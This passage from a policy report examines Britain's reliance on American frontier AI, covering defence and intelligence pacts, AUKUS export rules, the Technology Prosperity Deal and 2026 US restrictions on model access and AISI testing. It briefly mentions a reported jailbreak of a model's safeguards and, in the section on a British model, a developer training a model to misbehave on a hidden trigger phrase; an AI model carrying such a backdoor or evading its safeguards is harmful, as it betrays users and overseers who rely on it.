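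- In March 2025 the United States paused intelligence for Ukraine for about a week, and reportedly told Britain not to pass on anything that came from American sources.
- In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, because it thought American strikes on them were illegal.

Britain could take that last step because it had something to withhold. The United States has also used the relationship to press Britain on other subjects. In 2020 American officials warned that they might share less if Britain let the Chinese company Huawei into its 5G phone network. Britain banned Huawei's equipment that July. Ministers attributed the ban to new American sanctions on the company's chips, though they must also have had the warning in mind.

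### AUKUS

Pillar I of AUKUS will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II, the part relevant here, covers other advanced military technology, including AI, quantum devices and hypersonic missiles. Pillar I has its own treaties, but Pillar II relies on separate project arrangements and each country's defence budget.

The AI work under AUKUS is real but narrow. Brookes's *AUKUS Pillar II* describes an early trial at a British airbase in which the three countries ran AI models on drones. In July 2025 they put jointly developed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft to analyse data from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The aim, according to the Australian Department of Defence, is to find submarines faster than human operators could alone. The department's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) adds that the partners have used joint models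 on robots meant to disrupt a landing from the sea. These are specialised military systems, and none of the published work lets Britain use an American frontier model.

The partners have been slow to turn trials into equipment. The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* reports a common complaint that the programme is a "solution in search of a problem", though it argues that useful work on export rules and joint operations is under way. At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, said "we talked too much and delivered too little", according to Mondaq's *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*. The ministers then announced a first joint product, interchangeable equipment for undersea drones, with deliveries from 2027.

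There has been some progress since. In September 2026 the Royal Navy fired an American heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre undersea drone made in Plymouth. The Prime Minister's Office said it was the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine. David Nockels, who runs Pillar II in the Australian government, argues that much of the work is classified, so the public record probably understates the progress. Still, by late 2026 the known results were mostly trials.

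The partners have made more use of an exemption from America's arms-export rules. Normally, an American company needs a licence to send a foreign customer anything on the US Munitions List, including technical data. Since September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to exchange most of those items without one, under a rule described in Mondaq's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade*. Britain and Australia first had to satisfy the United States that their own export controls were strict enough, so Britain gave up some freedom to decide whom it sells to.

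By mid-2026, about 620 Australian organisations had registered and given nearly 2,500 notices of exports to Britain and America, according to the Australian Department of Defence. Licence-free exports from Australia had passed A$460 million. These figures show that companies use the scheme, but reveal little about how readily American companies share their best technology with British ones.

The exemption also does not cover items on the Excluded Technology List. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, a copy of the list as of December 2025, includes long-range missile technology, nuclear weapons, the F-22 fighter and parts of submarine design. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises American regulations, reports an official estimate that about 18 per cent of licence requests for Britain and Australia would fall outside the exemption. The State Department will review the list every year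 for the first five years, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*.

No entry on the list names AI, but a model could still be excluded from the exemption. The Munitions List has a category for new military items that fit nowhere else, and everything in it stays outside the exemption unless the State Department decides otherwise in writing. If officials classified an unusually dangerous model as a weapon, it would probably fall into that category. A commercial model that is not on the Munitions List needs no arms-export licence, so the exemption would not help Britain if Washington restricted the model under some other power.

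AUKUS has survived a change of leader in all three countries and a Pentagon review in 2025. But the American government can add to the excluded list without Britain's agreement, and Congress can repeal the law behind the exemption. Australia is now lobbying Congress to shorten the list.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed their main agreement on AI, the Technology Prosperity Deal, at Chequers on 18 September 2025. It also covers nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* gives the full text. The AI part proposes joint research, some sharing of public computing power, and exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. AISI and its American counterpart would work on testing standards and exchange staff.

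The memorandum doesn't promise Britain access to a frontier model. The two governments "intend" to do what it describes, but they create no legal obligations and commit no money. If they can't agree on a date to end it, either can leave with 180 days' notice. The memorandum also takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, so America could hold it up without using the exit clause.

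The United States suspended the technology deal within three months. Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that officials confirmed the suspension in December 2025, and that the British side said Washington wanted trade concessions unrelated to technology. The disputes included British limits on American farm products, online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent tax on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) quotes a British spokesperson who hoped to resume work "as quickly as possible".

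Talks restarted in February 2026 with nuclear power and fusion, according to *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume* (Miller, 2026). In late October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still called the revival partial, with no agreement on Britain's digital tax or online safety. Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss the tax, which raises roughly £800 million a year, while Trump has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

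Some cooperation has gone ahead anyway. In September the two governments arranged a supercomputing partnership between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and an American fusion laboratory at Princeton, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). Burnham also launched work on the defence partnership on AI and autonomy, which will link a Ministry of Defence taskforce with the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Officials can evidently keep working together while their governments argue about tax. But the suspension is a bad sign for a larger bargain, because if Britain gave up frontier AI under an agreement with the same trade condition, a dispute over chlorinated chicken could delay what it was promised in return.

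### The memoranda with AI companies

The British government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) says they cover AI in public services, training and recruiting staff, security research, and the companies' expansion in Britain. The memoranda are all non-binding, and Britain has little means of enforcing them.

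Non-binding agreements with AI companies have some use, because they give officials a contact and make it mildly embarrassing for a company to ignore them. That was apparently not enough to get AISI an early look at Mythos 5.1. A department that pays for an AI service can sue if the supplier breaks the contract, but such contracts normally excuse a supplier that has to obey its own government. *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (Turobov, 2025) argues that a government in this position has "rented access", on terms that people elsewhere can change. Those changes may come with little notice.

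### Which of these bind anyone?

| Arrangement | Legally binding? | How America could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual Defence Agreement | Yes, on both governments | Refuse a particular transfer, or end information sharing with at least a year's notice |
| UKUSA | Probably not | Give notice at any time, or share less |
| AUKUS export exemption | On American officials, while the rule lasts | Lengthen the excluded list, or repeal the law |
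| Technology Prosperity Deal | No | Give 180 days' notice, or suspend it |
| Memoranda with AI companies | No | Order the company to stop |

Nothing Britain has signed on frontier AI binds the American government or an American developer. That matters, but legal force is a poor guide to how long cooperation lasts. The UKUSA intelligence agreement has lasted eighty years with hardly any legal force, while Congress took less than two years to override the promise that Churchill and Roosevelt had both signed.

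A treaty would not fully protect Britain from decisions by Congress or the president. In American law a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, and presidents have left treaties without asking Congress. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan that way, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Britain could complain that America had broken international law, but it could not make an American court preserve British access to a model.

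A treaty can still make a cut-off slower and more awkward. An official can quickly restrict access under a memorandum, but breaking a treaty would mean overcoming resistance from lawyers, allies and probably some senators. A notice period would help even more, because it would give Britain time to move hospitals and banks to other models. The best protection for the nuclear and intelligence arrangements has been America's own need for them, which a treaty cannot create.

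### Could Britain copy one of them for AI?

Under the nuclear model, America would give Britain the weights of a frontier model to run on secure British computers for defence and intelligence. The agreement would cover each later model that America supplied to its own armed forces, so Britain would not have to renegotiate every few months. Britain would accept strict security and offer its testing and cyber expertise in return.

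This would give Britain a working copy that nobody could switch off remotely. But although the American government makes its own warheads, it does not own Claude or GPT. It would have to buy a licence that covered Britain too, or force a company to hand over its most valuable property. The company would reasonably worry that its model could be stolen from a second country's computers. An agreement limited to defence would also leave out almost everyone who uses AI. A few thousand people with security clearance can look after warheads, but the health service alone employs well over a million.

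Britain also could not assume it would get the newest model. A clause like the one in the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement would let the American government withhold anything it thought too risky to share, and it would be most likely to withhold the latest model. Not having that model would hurt Britain most in cyber defence, where an older model is least useful.

Under the **intelligence model**, AISI and its American counterpart would by default share what they learned about frontier models, including results from before release, and put staff in each other's offices. This model copes best with rapid change because the agreement would cover whatever the testers found, so it wouldn't need amending for each new model. The Technology Prosperity Deal already proposes exchanging staff, and the institutes have tested models together.

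The difficulty is that GCHQ and the NSA collect their own intelligence and can decide to share it, whereas AI testers can examine a model only if its developer lets them. A developer could refuse to let American testers pass its secrets to Britain, or give those testers less in the first place. Britain would also get only information about frontier models, which would help a minister judge the risks but would not give a bank a model to run its fraud checks on.

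America would also have less to lose from a breakdown in AI cooperation than in intelligence cooperation. No other country can offer it Britain's bases in Cyprus or access to the Cornish cables, but it could replace British AI testing by expanding its own testing centre. It evidently did not think British testing indispensable when it cut AISI's access in autumn 2026.

Under the **AUKUS model**, Washington would exempt approved British organisations from any order restricting foreigners' use of frontier models. This would be a standing version of the exemption it refused Britain in June 2026. It suits commercial technology better than the other arrangements do, because the companies would keep their model weights and sell to British customers as usual, and the American government would only have to promise not to stop them.

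The exceptions could easily remove most of the promise's value, because a list of excluded models would probably start with the most capable ones, which are the ones Britain would want the agreement for. A yearly review would also be far too slow. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1, and a model excluded in January might be obsolete before officials looked at it again. Britain would need new models to be covered automatically unless America objected within a short deadline, whereas AUKUS excludes new kinds of weapon by default.

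Approving users would also be difficult. Australia's 620 registered organisations gave about four export notices each in nearly two years, while a single bank might send a model thousands of requests an hour. The agreement would therefore have to approve whole organisations and let them police their own staff. A large bank or hospital trust could manage that, but a plumber who uses a chatbot for invoices would not apply, so Britain would have to decide which users it most needed to protect.

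Even a generous export exemption would not oblige American companies to sell to Britain. OpenAI could raise its prices, withdraw a model or serve American customers first when chips were short, all without the American government breaking its commitments. Britain could ask Washington to make companies treat British customers as they treat American ones. That would be a much larger request than any in AUKUS, whose export exemption lets companies trade with Britain but does not require them to.

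## What happened when Washington restricted British access in 2026?

The American government restricted access to frontier models three times between June and September 2026, despite its agreements with Britain.

| What Britain went without | From | Until | How Washington did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | 1 July for Fable 5, later for Mythos 5 | Legal order |
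| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, except for selected partners | 26 June | 9 July | Request to OpenAI |
| AISI's pre-release access to some new models | 1 September | 11 October, reportedly | Request to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly |

### The June order

In early June Anthropic launched two very capable models. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, which is good at finding flaws in software, went only to selected organisations. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners on its own staff in America. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

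Nobody disputes that the order existed. Anthropic announced it the day it was issued, and a US official confirmed it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter containing the order four days later.

The reasons are less clear, because the letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company thought someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too.

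Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that the head of Amazon had raised concerns with the White House first. Anthropic's account is more detailed than Kessler's, but the company had a product to defend and may not have seen all the government's evidence.

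AISI and other groups tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Despite AISI's part in the testing, Britain had no say when Washington decided the safeguards weren't good enough.

Keir Starmer's government spent that weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reported that the effort failed. The well-known claim that there was "zero chance" of an exemption comes from one unnamed source close to Trump who spoke to The Telegraph. The outcome is consistent with that claim, since the public in Britain got Fable 5 back only when everyone else did.

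A carve-out for British people would have been hard to use anyway, because Anthropic could not tell a British user from a Chinese one, which is why it had switched the models off. Exempting named organisations was more practical, and Lutnick did that for Mythos 5 on 26 June. His second letter covered a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all the partners were American. The exemption therefore restored access for British engineers at those companies, but not for engineers at British companies.

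Lutnick lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that by then Anthropic had added safeguards and given the American government expanded early access to both models. Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). These accounts describe a settlement between Anthropic and its own government, and British lobbying plays no part in them. Organisations outside America had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working out with officials which of them could have it.

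### GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said publicly that officials had asked for this. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes the request to two White House offices, citing one unnamed source, who said officials were worried about the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

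Sam Altman told his staff that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on the company's forum, and the restricted stage ended then. Most British customers waited 13 days, as did most American customers.

### Did the government have the power to do it?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Other departments normally review applications for export licences. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not require those departments' approval and that no such review took place in June.

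The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. A 2018 law allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate rule covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia but not Britain. Mayer Brown calls the use of these grounds against all foreigners worldwide unprecedented.

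Both grounds concern exports, and letting a foreigner use a model is probably not an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department itself advised that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it.

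The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the same rules let a company in America give a foreigner a finished program, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the underlying code from it. If that risk does not make the program an export, it is hard to see why the risk of copying should make access to a model one.

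An American customer with employees in Canada sued on these grounds on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the order a week later. Even a strong legal case would be little use to a British hospital, since a court might take months to decide it and Congress could then change the law. The government also showed with GPT-5.6 that it can get much the same result by asking. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

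### What Parliament heard in July

Onwurah's committee published its report on technology and science diplomacy on 7 July, a week after the order ended. The MPs warned that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies for access to technology. They found that the government had no list of countries it wanted to work with and took an "opportunistic approach" to international agreements, Times Higher Education reported. The MPs said ministers could share a list of needs in confidence with Parliament's intelligence and security committee if they thought it too dangerous to publish.

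Onwurah also warned that using Britain's scientific strengths as leverage "may not be sufficient" to secure reliable access. The June order supports her warning, because Britain got no exemption despite AISI's work on Fable 5. Her remark that partners could cut Britain off at a "whim" goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the Commerce Department cited a security risk and its order also cut off American customers' access to the same models.

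The day before the report came out, Oxford researchers briefed MPs on a related weakness. They estimated that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent (*Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, Oxford Martin School, 2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a control plane, the software that manages the servers. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, said that if those companies or their governments restricted access, the machines in British data centres could become unusable.

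The 0.1 per cent figure looks about right. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents were 10 to 15 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, 0.1 per cent would be 12,000 to 17,000, or two to three Isambard-AIs. The 4 per cent figure seems high, because it would mean roughly 460,000 to 700,000 H100s in Britain. These would draw 500 to 700 megawatts, or about a quarter to a third of all the data-centre capacity connected to the grid. But even if the true share were 1 per cent, foreign companies would control nine-tenths of it.

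Awad's warning also goes beyond what happened in June, when Anthropic's models became unavailable through the cloud but the servers in Britain kept running everything else. An American order to shut British customers out of the servers themselves would be far more hostile, and Washington has not tried it.

### The September restriction

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved American organisations only. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it for pre-release testing, although similar American testers had. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release the previous week, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

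On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched two days earlier. AISI could presumably still use the public versions, but by then it would be too late to change anything before launch.

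The evidence for this is weaker than for the June order because it comes from unnamed officials, but it is still fairly good because they came from both governments. An American official told Politico that the reason was that "they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither company would comment. Butcher later wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models, but the other reports describe a request.

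The official's claim about a standing policy could be true even though AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, because the Americans may have tested it first. If so, Britain could still test models, but only after Washington had finished, and a slow American review could leave no time before launch.

It is less certain that this request explains Mythos 5.1. AISI's own testing accident in July is another possible reason. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests after the accident. But Anthropic let at least one outside partner test Mythos 5.1, so the pause can't be the whole explanation. AISI had also tested Mythos 5 in July, when that model, like Mythos 5.1 later, was restricted to selected American organisations. The change between July and September therefore applied to AISI in particular.

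The request is unlikely to have been punishment for Burnham, who contradicted Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, because Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI three weeks earlier.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had led the Trump administration to reverse the request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal is plausible, but the explanation is less certain, because the original request was to wait for American tests, and the Americans may simply have finished them. If Narayan did persuade the White House, nobody has reported what he offered in return. He evidently didn't promise to keep quiet, since he was due to give a speech the next day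 saying that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

The Telegraph's report also named Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models AISI could see again. If that is accurate, a London-based laboratory had needed White House approval to show its unreleased models to the British government.

### Has AISI tested the models released since?

AISI has tested at least GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so OpenAI must have cooperated, but this does not show whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before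 the public did.

By late November AISI had published no tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, or of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company released that month. AISI doesn't publish everything, so it may have tested them privately. But it wrote in December that it expected to test other laboratories' models, which suggests that it had not yet tried Anthropic's latest on Zero Energy. The October reversal allowed developers to share models with AISI again but did not require them to.

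### Did Britain do better than other allies?

The June order covered every foreigner, with no exception for Britain or any other ally in Five Eyes or NATO. The European Union, after weeks of negotiating for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. Leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for sharing the most capable models that month, but Lutnick's list on 26 June still contained only American organisations.

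Before the order, Britain had been ahead on access. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, while the EU was still negotiating over Mythos. The September reports were about Britain because it had regular pre-release access that Washington could interrupt, which most allies did not.

The reported reversal in October was probably a favour to Britain, since the reports mention only AISI. Britain's privileged access seems to mean that it sees more than other allies in normal times and regains access sooner after an interruption. Britain was not exempt when Washington was worried about a particular model.

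### How often do models reach Britain late?

Before June 2026, Britain rarely had to wait for a new model, and the American government seldom caused the delays that did occur. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares when each model reached Britain and the EU with when it reached the United States.

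| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or not at all | 7% | 11% |
| The same, for Meta alone | about 15% | about 26% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | None | 71 days |

Seven per cent of 375 releases is about 26 in eight years. Epoch AI ranked none of them as the most capable model of its time. The EU's 71-day wait was for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, and European developers could already build on the model through Anthropic's API.

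The study found 68 late or missing releases in Britain and the EU together, and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. The main problem was data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. It affected models that handle images, audio or live video more often than models that handle text. Britain has broadly the same data protection law as the EU, but its regulator explained sooner how the law applied and enforced it less aggressively. Nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

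These findings are reassuring about companies, because American developers want British customers and usually serve them at once. Where they held back, Parliament could often have removed the obstacle, though it might have had good reasons to keep it. Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 no public release reached Britain late.

The study is a poor guide to what the American government might do, because its data stop just before the June order. On 11 June, eight years of prompt releases would have given a bank little reason to expect a restriction. The study suggests that American security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europe than regulation. It also counts releases without weighting them by importance, so a minor speech model counts as much towards the 7 per cent as Fable 5 would have.

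### Can Washington cut Britain off whenever it likes?

The pessimistic reading is that Washington can restrict British access again. One cabinet secretary, without warning anyone abroad or consulting other departments, sent a single letter that stopped foreigners from using two models. The September request required even less action, because the companies seem to have agreed to it. Kessler had already told Congress in July that the government could use its export powers again. It would not have to end any agreement with Britain first.

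The optimistic reading is that the disruptions were short and diplomacy ended one of them. The June order lasted 18 days, GPT-5.6 took 13 days to reach the public, and AISI's trouble with new models lasted about 40 days. Such disruptions also carry a commercial risk for America. In August five Democratic senators warned the administration that customers and allies might turn to Chinese models if American ones could be withdrawn without notice. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The order may not have caused that rise, but American officials have a commercial motive to keep interruptions brief.

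There is little evidence that diplomacy worked. British lobbying over models used by the public and businesses failed in June. Lobbying may have worked in October, but it then concerned a testing arrangement involving a few dozen specialists, and Washington gave up very little by restoring it.

Whether 18 days is short depends on the user. Suppliers of critical computer services often promise that their services will work 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year. Eighteen days is 432 hours, nearly 50 times as much. A company that used Fable 5 to draft documents could switch to an older Claude model or to GPT-5.5 and hardly notice. A hospital that had built its appointments system around Fable 5 would have been seriously disrupted, and a security team would have lost its best tool for finding flaws before attackers did.

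The forty-day interruption was long for AISI too, because it covered more than half of the time Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's best model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

Both readings are partly right, because Washington can cut Britain off at any time but has so far restored access within weeks. Britain can prepare for interruptions of that length by keeping other models ready, but it can't prepare in the same way for one that lasts years. The events of 2026 don't show how likely such a long interruption is.

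Britain was free to build frontier AI throughout 2026, but this did not help it in either dispute. Nobody can train a frontier model in 18 days, so Starmer could not threaten to. If Britain had already promised not to build one, events in June would have gone much the same way. The right to build would matter more in a cut-off lasting several years, because Britain might have time to use it.

In their warning, the senators identified a different protection, Britain's ability to switch to non-American models. Britain would keep that ability under a treaty that barred it only from building frontier AI. If the treaty also required it to use only American models, Washington would lose much of its reason to restore access quickly.

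## What do British institutions want instead?

Britain can switch away from American models only if it has an alternative, and British institutions disagree about what that should be. *Locked in*, published in November 2026 by IPPR, a left-leaning London think tank, describes two camps. One would accept dependence on American AI and negotiate the best access it can get. The other wants Britain to rely on more countries and to make more of them rely on it. Some companies go further and want a British frontier model, while campaigners want to stop anyone from building the most capable systems.

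### A British frontier model

In *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026), BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, calls for a model built and hosted entirely in Britain, but does not say what it would cost. BAE argues that such a model would keep working if someone cut the country's undersea cables and satellite links. It also says that the armed forces could adapt the model quickly to new threats, defence data would stay under British law, and the project would train British engineers.

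Most of these benefits don't require a frontier model, or even a British one. An open-weight model on Isambard-AI would keep working if a cable were cut, its data would stay in Bristol, and the Ministry of Defence could fine-tune it as much as it wanted. But Britain would not know how the developer had trained the model. A hostile developer could train a model to misbehave when given a particular phrase, and testers might never find the phrase. The armed forces therefore have a good reason to want a model whose whole training Britain controls, especially as the best open-weight models are Chinese, though it wouldn't have to be the most capable model in the world to avoid this risk.

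BAE also defines frontier AI loosely, as an advanced system on British soil. Lumen Sovereign, which BAE is helping to shape, could meet that definition without coming near the frontier.

Cosine, Lumen's developer, signed an open letter in September 2026 asking the government for at least £20 billion over five years. Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, reports that the signatories want a mixture of public investment, purchasing guarantees and investment alongside private companies. They mainly want compute, power, data centres and networks, but also ask for money for British-led models. They argue that countries without these will depend on others' decisions.

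The signatories would supply much of what they want the government to buy. They include BT and HPE, the American company that built Isambard-AI. Telefónica Tech, Leonardo and Sopra Steria, which belong to Spanish, Italian and French groups, also signed. Their support shows that foreign companies expect to profit from British sovereignty.

Twenty billion pounds would cover about 13 months of OpenAI's research compute at its 2026 rate, and would easily pay for one frontier-sized training run today. But if the forecast for 2028 is right, training a leading model that year will take about 15 times as many calculations as in 2026, and would cost £11 billion to £15 billion at this year's rental prices. Even if those prices halved, one training run would use more than a quarter of the money.

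*The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), from the Tony Blair Institute, makes essentially this objection, calling a British rival to ChatGPT "a mistake". The institute says Britain cannot match the scale and capital of the United States or China, and does not need to.

### A smaller model, or a laboratory for other people's

The Tony Blair Institute proposes a national open-source laboratory. Its staff would adapt existing open models for health care and science, build tools that government departments could share, and prepare British data for researchers and start-ups. They would also maintain open-source software that much of the economy relies on. The laboratory would grow out of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team that already builds AI tools for the government, and would have a small permanent staff and visiting fellows.

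The institute does not price the plan, but a laboratory the size of AISI would cost about £66 million a year. The institute estimates that open-source software was worth £46.5 billion to the British economy in 2020. That figure is weak evidence of what the laboratory would add, because Britain already gets most of that value from code that people in other countries wrote and gave away.

The plan's main weakness is that Britain would depend on others to train the models. The Alan Turing Institute wants Britain to train some of its own. Its new head, George Williamson, who used to run the government unit that builds equipment for the spy agencies, told The Guardian in October that Britain needs some AI it can use without anyone's permission (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). He accepts that his institute cannot match the big laboratories' budgets and suggests smaller,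 nationally owned models for start-ups to build on.

The institute's security research centre, CETaS, has a technical argument for this approach. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that CETaS expects breakthroughs to come from combined techniques, hybrid systems and specialised models, and thinks larger models alone are unlikely to produce them. If CETaS is right, Britain's shortage of chips matters less. But the leading laboratories can pursue the same ideas, and they have far more chips to test them on.

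A modest model costs much less than a frontier one. Renting the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used for V3 would cost £4 million to £6 million, although staff, data and failed experiments would cost several times more. Finding users is harder. A hospital can already download a better foreign model for free, and will choose a British one only if it cares who trained it. Without institutions committed to using the model, Britain could easily end up with one that its own government doesn't use. ai@cam recommends linking open-source development to public compute and to institutions that will adopt the results.

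### Enough chips to run models, and allies for the rest

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends enough computing capacity under British control for critical inference, which means running the models that essential services rely on. Any surplus would go to start-ups, universities and a set of technologies shared with other middle powers. The paper advises against trying to out-build America or China, because Britain has little money, expensive energy and a public that dislikes data centres.

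NATO members, for example, could agree common standards for cloud services, so they could buy together and change suppliers more easily. Chatham House also wants Sovereign AI, the government's investment fund, to back open-source developers in Europe and the Commonwealth. IPPR similarly thinks that middle powers could become indispensable if they pool real capabilities, but that none of them is likely to become so alone.

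Coleman, who works in public affairs at Oxford, and Lawrence, a former Treasury adviser, want Britain to have enough capacity by the end of this parliament to keep critical public, scientific and security work going if foreign models become unavailable. Nobody has published a price for this, partly because nobody has settled which services are critical. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, they propose that the AI Taskforce identify those services and publish a target for compute and power within six months. For scale, 50,000 more H100s at Isambard-AI's price would cost about £1.8 billion.

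Britain would still need models to run on the chips. If the Americans withdrew theirs, it would have to use open-weight models or whatever its partners could offer. Those partners have little compute, and the group would have to agree on who pays and who gets priority when chips are short. Britain's record in the European launcher organisation isn't encouraging. Pooling is still more affordable than a national frontier programme, and a group that shared models as well as chips would be harder for Washington to cut off.

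### Parts that other countries need

In April 2026 the government wanted to make Britain "an indispensable partner". In a speech at RUSI, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said that leverage comes from owning a part of the global technology system that others rely on. Her main example was chips. She said the AI chip market could reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, so a 5 per cent share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue.

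Ministers had expert support for this. In July 2025, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, called chip design "likely a once-in-20-years opportunity" in its *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*. It recommended training more designers and giving companies better access to finance and infrastructure. The AI Hardware Plan followed in 2026.

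Five per cent of the market would make Britain richer, but would give it leverage only if customers could not buy similar chips elsewhere. IPPR doubts that Britain will control a chokepoint on its own, even with ambitious reform. Arm came closest, but SoftBank of Japan owns most of it. British designers also depend on factories abroad and on American design software, which the US Commerce Department could stop them from buying. In May 2025 the department sent American software companies letters, similar to the one it later sent Anthropic, that stopped them selling chip-design tools to China for about five weeks.

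Coleman and Lawrence suggest two other things Britain could offer. One is space for American data centres. Under their proposed "compute for access" deals, Britain would give American developers good terms for hosting frontier compute in the country, in return for guaranteed access to the developers' models. Coleman and Lawrence think the developers would then have money at stake in Britain and a contractual reason to lobby Washington if it restricted supply again.

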